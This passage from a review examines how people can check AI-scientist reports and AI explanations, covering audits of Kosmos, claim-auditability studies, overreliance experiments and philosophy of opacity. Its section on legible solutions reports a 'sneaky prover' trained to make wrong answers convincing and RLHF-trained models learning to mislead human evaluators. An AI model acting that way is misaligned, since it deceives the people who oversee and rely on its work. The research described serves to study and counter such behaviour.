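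Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos does badly at interpretation because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Evaluators also noticed that it makes claims that are too strong. These results describe Kosmos as of late 2025.

The researchers checked two of Kosmos's main discoveries, about Alzheimer's disease and ageing, partly by rerunning Kosmos's data analysis agent. They gave the agent the same dataset and the claim to test, and in both cases all five repeat runs supported the claim. Repeating an analysis can catch a random slip, but it won't reveal a mistake the agent makes every time. The agent also tested the claims on other datasets and mostly supported them. Those results are better evidence about the biology, but they still depend on one program's analysis.

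### Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested Kosmos independently of Edison Scientific. They compared each of three hypotheses it had produced from public radiation datasets with a null model, which shows what chance alone would produce. They replaced Kosmos's genes with random ones thousands of times and counted how often the random genes did at least as well.

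| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA damage genes respond more strongly through the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
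| A score based on 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.66% |
| | | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% |

Kosmos proposed OGT and CDO1 as parts of one hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the evidence for that hypothesis mixed, with only CDO1 supported. They judged the p53 hypothesis refuted and the prostate cancer score ambiguous.

"Refuted" is too strong for the p53 hypothesis, which could still be true even though Kosmos had no good evidence for it. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of these (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. That is almost exactly the share of random gene sets that correlated at least as strongly. Even a perfect correlation would arise by chance in 2 of the 24 orders (8%), so four cell lines are too few to pass the usual 5% threshold.

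The CDO1 result is the most impressive, but Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the same data that Kosmos had used, a weakness they partly acknowledge. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because it stood out in those data, it would stand out again. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, 0.39% is 78 genes, and a system that searched the whole dataset could have reported any of those 78. A new set of cell lines would be a much better test.

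The prostate cancer score shows why the choice of null model matters. Its hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk of relapse rises with each unit of the score, has a *p*-value of 0.007 in an ordinary significance test. Many researchers would report that as a discovery, but more than a third of the random scores had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that many sets of genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, which predicts relapse.

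However, a hazard ratio per unit depends partly on how widely a score varies between patients. Concordance avoids this problem, and on that measure Kosmos's score beat about 98% of the random scores. Kosmos's score probably contains some information about relapse, though perhaps nothing new.

Three hypotheses are too few to give an error rate, but checking them separately from the 102 statements is useful because a report can contain mostly accurate statements and still reach a conclusion that its data cannot support.

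### Claims that nobody can check

All these checks require a record of what the system did. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how often such records are missing. They built an AI scientist called XCIENTIST at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and compared it with three other systems on computing tasks such as traffic forecasting.

For each main claim, the audit checked up to three things: whether the cited source supports the idea, whether the system ran the method it describes, and whether the experiment supports the conclusion. A language model classified each as supported, mismatched or unverifiable. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, then searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable ones.

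| System | Claim records | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches at first | Mismatches after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 26 (7.2%) | 3 | 4 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 51 (41.8%) | 7 | 23 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 56 (50.5%) | 1 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 65 (58.6%) | 6 | 16 |

Unverifiable claims are often true. The wider search found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable records, showed that 35 were mismatches, and left 28 unresolved.

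XCIENTIST's advantage is large, but its builders ran the comparison. They designed the system to keep the links between sources, code and results that their audit checks, and they also organised the other systems' records for the audit. XCIENTIST plausibly does keep better records, but an independent audit might find a smaller gap.

People then reviewed 20 of the automated labels and kept 14. They changed the other six to "supported", five after finding records that the model had not seen and one after reading a citation differently. These changes might suggest that the model was too strict, but the review included too few "supported" labels to show how often the model makes the more serious mistake of approving a false claim. There were only five, and the reviewers agreed with all of them.

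A count of mismatches also gives trivial ones the same weight as ones that undermine a conclusion. In a trivial case, XCIENTIST reported improvements of 1.06% to 1.75% when the correct range was 1.05% to 1.76%. In a serious one, it claimed that one part of a model was essential because errors rose sharply without it. The experiment had not removed that part but had skipped its training and left a random or frozen version in place, which could have caused the errors.

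### Experts and AI judges

Checking hundreds of claims is slow, so readers may instead ask experts or language models which ones look right. The largest study of such judgements is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge AI-generated hypotheses about the questions in their own papers. The AI models received each paper's question and background but not its hypotheses. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering how novel, feasible and likely to be true each AI-generated hypothesis was, and whether they would adopt it.

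Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. They rated these ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. This preference may be partly reasonable, since people usually have good reasons for their hypotheses, but it could also make them too lenient towards a report that confirms what they already think.

Language models were poor substitutes for the experts. The researchers gave three models the same rating instructions, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' on any measure. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings. The models tended to rate everything slightly above the middle of the scale. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the experts' ratings did better. In biology, it correctly identified which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time.

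Nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, so a model whose judgments matched the experts' perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. Asking an expert can help to decide which claims are worth checking, but it does not replace checking them.

Bao and colleagues also found that every model proposed null hypotheses, such as "this drug has no effect", less often than people did. People checking a report by an AI scientist should therefore ask whether it addresses the possibility of no effect, as was necessary with the p53 hypothesis, for example.

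### Two ways to divide the work

Two proposals from November 2026 try to reserve people's time for decisions that software cannot make. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, start from the problem that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where Lean had checked a different argument from the written one. The same thing can happen in statistics if an AI system runs a different test from the one that a paper describes. They propose four points at which a person decides:

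1. Before the checks, the person states the claims, what would count as success, and any wording that the software must not interpret for itself.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted each claim.
3. After an audit has compared the checks with the original claims, the person decides whether to retry, accept or amend each mismatch, or to give up on the claim.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms a record of which decisions came from people and which from AI.

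Eigner and colleagues tried the first part of this process on two short claims. One was that the largest value of *x*e⁻ˣ, for *x* of at least 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings in Lean, refuting the first and proving the second. Whoever made the claim would then have to say which reading they meant.

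This example shows the value of asking a person, but it is far simpler than a typical research report. Eigner and colleagues did not carry out the audit or the later human decisions. The same AI writes the instructions for every tool in their system, so it could misread a claim the same way each time and the tools' results would still agree.

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) propose using Lean for empirical science as well. An AI system lists the assumptions it needs, a person approves or rejects them, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows from them. The person also confirms that the conclusion answers the original question.

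One of their test problems concerns a box of 50 balls. Someone has drawn ten balls, all black, and wants to know the chance that the next is black too. Across similar boxes, the fraction of black balls has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose that each box has its own chance of receiving a black ball whenever someone adds one, and that this chance follows a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions, with parameters *a* and *b*. The answer is then

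(*a* + 10) / (*a* + *b* + 10).

If the standard deviation of 0.1 refers to the actual fraction of black balls in the boxes, *a* is 21.3, *b* is 7.1 and the answer is about 0.815. If it refers to the underlying chance, *a* is 13.3, *b* is 4.4 and the answer is about 0.840. Lean would accept a correct derivation of either, so a person has to decide which assumption fits the boxes.

Medvedev and colleagues gave two AI systems this problem and three others, about estimating fish populations, boiling salted water and cooling coffee. Both systems answered all four correctly. The longest proof had 428 lines, and a person had to read 97 of them, the most for any of the eight proofs. Across all eight, people read 292 of 2,277 lines, or 13%. The effort may have been greater than these counts suggest, because a person reviewed the longest proof in six rounds.

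This approach handles the reasoning from stated assumptions to a conclusion well, but that is only one part of an empirical report. It cannot detect a mislabelled mouse or a misquoted paper if a person accepts the false statement as an assumption. It also cannot prove a general theory from observations without further assumptions, such as a model of how probable the observations would be if the theory were true. In studies like those Kosmos carries out, people would probably spend most of their time on these assumptions.

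### Choosing which claims to check

Under either proposal, readers still have to choose what to check, because checking everything takes too long. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a Kosmos run does 4.1 months of expert work, so an expert would need about that long to redo it all.

A Kosmos report contains about 75 to 100 claims. Suppose that a report has 100 claims, 5 of them false, and a reader checks 20 at random without making any mistakes. The chance that the reader finds no false claim is

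(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.

The reader would have to check 45 claims to bring this chance below 5%. If the main conclusion depends on a single false claim, a random sample of 20 will miss that claim 80% of the time, and the reader would have to check 95 claims to bring the risk down to 5%.

Random checks are good for estimating how reliable a report is overall. If a reader checks 20 of a report's 100 claims at random and finds that 4 are false, they can expect roughly 16 more among the other 80, but will not know which. To find out whether the main conclusion is sound, the reader should work out which claims it depends on and check all of those.

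Suppose the conclusion depends on 8 of the 100 claims. The reader can check these 8 and use the remaining 12 checks on a random sample of the other 92. If one of the 8 is false, the reader is certain to find it. The chance of missing all four of the other false claims rises from 40% to 57%, but this approach is usually still worthwhile because those four do not affect the conclusion.

The arithmetic works only if the reader can tell which claims matter, which may take as much expertise as checking them. The evidence on Kosmos suggests checking the interpretations early, because they failed most often and a rater could judge them without rerunning any code. The analyses behind them need checking next, since a reasonable interpretation of a wrong result is still wrong. Eigner and colleagues would also prioritize claims that have two possible readings and claims on which different tools disagree.

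A reader who checks only a sample of the claims in a report cannot tell what the report omits. Each discovery in a Kosmos report draws on eight or nine of the roughly 200 tasks in a run. Every reported claim could pass its check while the failed attempts remain in notebooks that the report does not cite, as in a paper that hides a search through many factors.

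## How explanations affect the people who check them

Readers who can check only some of the claims in a report have to choose which ones, and a convincing explanation may lead them to skip a claim that is wrong. An explanation can also help by showing a reader exactly where a mistake lies. Researchers have run many experiments to test which of these happens, mostly with members of the public judging single answers.

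### Overrating one's own understanding

People often think they understand an explanation better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because writing the explanations made them notice what they did not know. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories such as film plots.

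A reader who feels that an explanation makes sense may well stop checking it, so this illusion could let mistakes through. The experiment also suggests a simple precaution, which is to explain a claim in one's own words before accepting it. This will expose gaps in the reader's understanding, but it won't expose a coherent false account, such as one a doctor could fluently give of how asthma might protect people from dying of pneumonia.

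### How researchers measure reliance

Overreliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. People rely on a system appropriately when they do neither. To measure this, researchers show participants the AI's answers to questions with known solutions and count how often participants accept its right and wrong answers.

Both counts are necessary, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose that each decision has two options and the AI is right in a fraction *q* of cases. If people accept a fraction *a* of its right answers and *b* of its wrong ones, their own accuracy is

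*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose an explanation makes people more trusting in general and raises both *a* and *b* by *d*. Their accuracy changes by *d*(2*q* − 1). If the AI is right 80% of the time, a rise of 10 points in both improves accuracy by 6 points, although people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is right only 30% of the time, the same rise lowers accuracy by 4 points. The difference *a* − *b* better shows whether people can tell the answers apart than accuracy does.

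Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on the AI and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation.

### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

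In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

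Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The model had useful information about its own reliability, but its usual explanations did not convey it. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people judged more accurately which answers were correct.

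Experiments from 2026 give a more mixed picture. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. These participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right and four wrong answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. About 25 people took part in each of five conditions:

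| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fully support this. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by less than 4 points, and every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest,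 at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation.

People shown the two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, but they still accepted nearly half of them. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of only seven mistaken acceptances out of 96 (45 instead of 52), which could easily be chance.

Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written those arguments afterwards. Only 56.5% found the actual reasoning helpful. When they found it helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

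*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that explanations affected people's responses to correct advice more than their responses to wrong advice. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, this does not show that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. The findings are milder than those of Bansal and colleagues, but people in both experiments followed a good deal of wrong advice.

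### Making mistakes cheaper to find

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much work it saves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes in five experiments with 731 people. An AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and in some conditions an explanation showed the route. In an easy maze, people could check the suggestion about as quickly without the explanation, so it made little difference. In a hard maze, checking a highlighted route took much less effort than searching for one, and people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to read or when a correct answer earned them more money.

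This helps explain why so many other experiments found no benefit. A reader given an explanation of why a review sounds positive still has to read the review to check it. A route through a maze is a kind of proof, because anyone who follows it and hits a wall knows the suggestion was wrong. Many explanations in science can't be checked this way. A SHAP value gives the reader no steps to follow, and testing whether the input it scores matters in the world may take months in a laboratory.

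The layout of an explanation also affects how easily people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats and planted a single mistake in some of them. Three of the formats were:

| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the planted mistake | Saw a mistake in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
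| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Lim and colleagues see a mismatch between what people like and what helps them check. The evidence is clearest for the format with a plan, which was the most popular even though people missed over 40% of the errors in it. But people most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and they did locate most of the errors in it. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% also reflect few cases, since they would correspond to 2 and 5 people out of 26.

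Another way to make checking easier is to give people the evidence itself. In the fact-checking experiment, people who used the underlying evidence relied less on the AI by their own account, while those who used its explanations relied on it more. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. A controlled comparison by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had a similar result. People who read a language model's explanation of a factual claim worked faster than people who read retrieved passages and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the model when it was wrong. Giving people arguments for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but did not work significantly better than the passages alone.

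### Turning model outputs into stories

Many researchers think that ordinary readers would do better with a story than with a list of SHAP values. Martens, Hinns and colleagues introduced XAIstories in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a model's prediction, the facts of the case and the SHAP values, and asked for a plausible, fluent account of why the model might have made that prediction.

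Three of the four surveys measured opinions. Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists did in 77.8%. In another survey, about misclassified photographs, people judged the machine's story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. Five data scientists complained that the stories went beyond the facts. One published example supports their complaint. The loan applicant is listed as renting in the data, but the story puts the applicant in "their own house".

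The remaining survey tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people answered questions about a credit model, using a story for some and a SHAP plot for others. With a story, 83.8% chose the correct one-sentence summary of the model's reasons, compared with 33.8% with a plot. People were also better at predicting how the model would respond to changed inputs when they had a story (64.7% against 48.5%). The stories improved people's understanding of the model as the explanation described it, but Martens and colleagues did not test whether people could tell when the model was wrong.

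*Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of preferences, based on 379 valid questionnaires. More people agreed that stories were easy to understand than said so of SHAP plots (76.1% against 66.0% in one version). All the measures were self-ratings, including "memory retention", for which people estimated how well an explanation would help them remember.

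In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, and three quarters of them also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive story justifying it. None of the three kinds of story significantly changed people's accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when they read a neutral story than when they saw only the prediction.

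Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People who read stories followed more of both, and in some conditions the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Of the people who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 22.5% of those who read persuasive stories and 23.8% of those who read extremely persuasive ones. These later analyses were exploratory, and the difference in how many people outperformed the AI was not statistically significant. The main result is more secure because the researchers had planned that analysis in advance. It also fits the arithmetic above, since extra trust in an AI that is right 70% of the time brings only a small gain.

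An experiment without human readers reached a similar result for accuracy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models as readers and had them estimate how far a forecast of a household's electricity use was from the truth. They chose the right error range 41.7% of the time from the data and SHAP values, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation. The paper reports that explanations inflated the models' confidence, but in this test the written explanation did not raise it significantly beyond the effect of the SHAP values and accuracy statistics. The same test is worth running with people, who may react quite differently.

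Other researchers have tried to measure how story-like an explanation is. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, propose seven automatic measures. One of them shuffles the sentences and calculates

(PPL of shuffled text − PPL of original) / PPL of original,

where PPL, or perplexity, is a measure of how surprising a language model finds the text. Shuffling should do more damage to a story than to a list. In their example, perplexity rose from 15.10 to 22.89 for the story, a score of 0.52, and from 4.65 to 6.49 for the list, a score of 0.40.

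Cedro and Martens argue that older measures give high scores to empty text, and illustrate this with a passage that includes the words "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". But one of their own measures has the same weakness. It squares the share of two-word sequences that are distinct and divides the result by the natural logarithm of perplexity. The empty passage scores 0.94² / ln 17.37, or 0.31, the same as the genuine story.

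None of the seven measures tests whether a story is true. Several methods given the same SHAP values for one loan applicant produced contradictory accounts. One said that the applicant's age of 22 raised the risk, and another said that it lowered the risk. The measures also don't test how a story affects its readers. Testing this is difficult even with human participants. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) points out that turning an explanation into a story usually changes its characters, order and level of detail all at once. If readers then do better or worse, it is hard to say which change was responsible. Extra detail alone may affect readers' judgments, as it did in the Linda problem.

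### Studies of professionals

Professionals might be harder to mislead, but there is little evidence about this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations by GPT-4 led readers to defer to its recommendations, even wrong ones. In a trial of software for planning nurses' shifts, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that participants welcomed explanations, and eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanations and less at the schedule. The explanations did not significantly change how many recommendations participants accepted. The paper suggests that the explanations reassured people without making them evaluate the advice.

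None of these experiments asked scientists to find mistakes in claims about their own field. The large study by Bao and colleagues asked scientists for opinions about untested hypotheses. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also had scientists check summaries extracted from their own papers, and only 0.3% called the summary of the paper's background and question a hallucination. Authors can check such a summary almost immediately because they know what they wrote. A scientist reading a new AI-written analysis lacks this advantage, so it would be wrong to assume that expertise alone protects against overreliance.

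### Illusions of understanding in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that similar mistakes could affect science as a whole. Lisa Messeri is an anthropologist and Molly Crockett a psychologist. They consider proposals to use AI to survey the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and judge research, and warn that science could end up producing more while understanding less. They distinguish three illusions:

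1. **Explanatory depth.** Scientists believe that they understand a phenomenon better than they do, because an AI system can predict it or produce an account of it.
2. **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists believe that they are exploring all the hypotheses they could test, when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
3. **Objectivity.** Scientists believe that an AI system has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects those of its developers and training data.

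A psychologist who uses a language model in place of human participants could run into three problems. The model's fluent answers may give the psychologist a false sense of knowing why people behave as they do. The psychologist may stop studying behaviour that a model cannot imitate, such as how people move around a room. And the answers may reflect the people who write most on the internet while seeming to represent everyone.

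The case for the first illusion is the strongest, because Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in people, although not in scientists using AI. There is some indirect evidence for the second. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI-assisted research covers about a 5% narrower range of topics. However, these scientists may know that they are choosing topics with plenty of data, in which case they are under no illusion. The third illusion is plausible, but harder to test.

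One reply to Messeri and Crockett is that scientists have always relied on things they do not fully understand, including instruments, software and colleagues in other fields. Messeri and Crockett can accept this, because they object to scientists misjudging how much they understand, and scientists can rely on others without doing that. They can also reasonably answer that colleagues trained in different places tend to make different mistakes, whereas thousands of scientists who use the same few models may all make the same one.

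Another reply is that AI can widen research. The search that found an unexpected structure for high-pressure ammonia gave chemists an idea they probably would not have tried. Such cases show that the narrowing is not inevitable, but not how common it is. That depends partly on whether scientists use AI to look for surprises or to do more of what they already do.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

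If people check an explanation only when checking is easy, developers could train models to make it easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using word problems from primary school mathematics. They first found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a larger model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

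1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the next round begins.

The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, such as a confident tone. The helpful prover therefore has to write solutions whose steps a weaker reader can follow. People with limited time also judged the solutions, and over the course of training they became more accurate on the helpful prover's work but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The same method therefore also produced a model that was better at deceiving people, though a developer would release only the helpful prover.

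Training the helpful prover to write solutions that are easy to check improved its accuracy only about half as much as training it for correct answers alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. If a computer can check every answer, accuracy matters more, but if a person has to decide which answers to trust, a less accurate model whose mistakes are visible may be safer. The method also requires problems with known answers, since the training has to reward correct solutions, and researchers do not have such answers for open scientific questions.

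Later work suggests that ordinary training can make the problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained on human approval, a standard way to make chatbots helpful. People who had a few minutes for each answer approved more of the models' answers after this training, even though the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming tasks. The models had learned, without being trained to deceive, to satisfy evaluators who could not always tell whether a convincing answer was correct.

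*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. One model trains only to solve problems, and a second rewrites its solutions to make them easier to check while keeping the same answers. Similarly, the version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof that Lean checked differed from the one written for people. A reader who verifies every step of the rewritten solution can trust its answer, but the first model may have reached that answer differently.

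## When to trust a hypothesis an AI proposes

Developers can reward a model for correct answers only if somebody already knows them. A scientist given a new hypothesis by an AI system has no known answer to check it against, but still has to decide what to do with it.

### Four decisions that people call trust

Suppose a model suggests that an untested compound will kill a dangerous bacterium. Trusting the model means expecting its suggestions to be good in general, and the best reason to expect this is its record on similar compounds. Relying on this suggestion means acting as if it were correct, for example by ordering a large batch. Accepting the hypothesis means treating it as established, so that other researchers can build on it. Judging it worth testing commits the chemist to much less, because even a compound that will probably fail can deserve a cheap test.

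Ting and colleagues similarly separate generating ideas, pursuing them and accepting them, and they suspect that AI may affect pursuit the most. They quote the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote that testing a hypothesis costs so much time, energy and money that economy would override every other consideration. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is worth testing if

*pV* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that it is true, *V* is the value of finding that out, and *C* is the cost of the test. If a success would be worth 1,000 times the cost, a chance of 1 in 500 is enough. AI lowers *C* for a lot of computational work, so more hypotheses become worth testing. Ting and colleagues are concerned that scientists will drift towards questions that AI makes easy, even if those questions matter less.

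### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers who doubt that scientists can rely on AI systems often point to the systems' opacity. Paul Humphreys developed the idea for computer simulations, and *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) examines his definition. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which for a simulation are its computations. The process is essentially opaque if human nature prevents the person from ever knowing them all.

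Beisbart objects that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant. If they are large steps, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given time, a scientist can know the result of each one. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek avoid this problem by calling a simulation opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct, an idea that comes from the debate over the four-colour theorem. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise.

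Neural networks are opaque in a further way, because nobody can say, in general, what a trained network's weights mean in terms of the thing the network is about. A climate scientist, by contrast, knows which physical equations a simulation solves, even without being able to follow every calculation. Anyone with access to a trained network can read its weights, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that there is nothing mysterious about how people train networks, and that students often write the training procedure themselves in a first course. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from users' limitations, such as a lack of technical skill. If so, better training for scientists will not remove it.

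### Duede's argument

The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks that opacity is often harmless in science. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Opacity is a problem when the network's output is the scientist's reason for believing a claim, because nobody can examine what led to the output.
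2. A network can instead direct a scientist's attention to a hypothesis, which the scientist then justifies by other means.
3. The network's output is then no part of the justification, so its opacity cannot weaken it.

Duede's clearest example is the theorem about knots. A network's predictions and saliency scores led mathematicians to a conjecture, but neither appears in the proof of the final theorem. Duede argues that the case shows opacity is harmless even if the saliency scores made the network less opaque, because the scores only ranked inputs whose meaning the mathematicians already knew. They could have found the same three inputs more slowly, by training networks on different combinations.

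Duede's other example is a neural network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to forecast where aftershocks would occur. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the standard theory. Three quantities describing stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in its forecasts. Duede concludes that the network led geophysicists to a better theory, which they could then justify without it.

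This example is much weaker than Duede suggests. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, pointed out that the same researchers had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 in 2017, using the same kind of stress measures and no deep network. Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's 13,451 parameters with a logistic regression that had two. They then left out stress altogether and used only the distance *r* from the fault rupture and the average slip *d* of the main earthquake, both in metres:

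score = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*)).

For a slip of 1 metre, the score falls from 0.71 at 10 kilometres to 0.19 at 100 kilometres. This model reached an AUC of 0.86. It was no more useful than the network for issuing warnings, since only about 5% of the places that either model marked as likely to have aftershocks had them.

Duede's argument still holds, because a hypothesis with independent support does not depend on the network that suggested it. But this network does not seem to have suggested anything new. Stress generally weakens with distance from a fault, so the network may have learned little more than that aftershocks happen nearby. Nobody could see this in its 13,451 parameters, so its opacity may have hidden the lack of novelty. Opacity can therefore mislead scientists about which ideas are worth pursuing, even when it does not weaken the eventual justification.

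### Cheap, costly and impossible tests

Duede's argument depends on being able to justify the hypothesis without the network, which is much easier in some fields than in others. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that uses ideas from the philosophy of explanation to organise how a language model generates hypotheses. Its developers tried it on data science, where they could turn each hypothesis into an algorithm and run it. When a hypothesis is this easy to test, it hardly matters where it came from.

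Expensive tests change how researchers decide what to pursue. If a laboratory can afford to test only 10 of the 500 drug candidates a model suggests, and the model provides only a list of scores, chemists have little to discuss beyond its past accuracy. They would like to know what the 500 have in common and whether the model selected them for a good reason. Researchers who can't afford new data may also be tempted to test a hypothesis on the data it came from, as happened with Kosmos's hypothesis about the gene CDO1. The test then doesn't provide independent justification, and Duede's argument does not apply.

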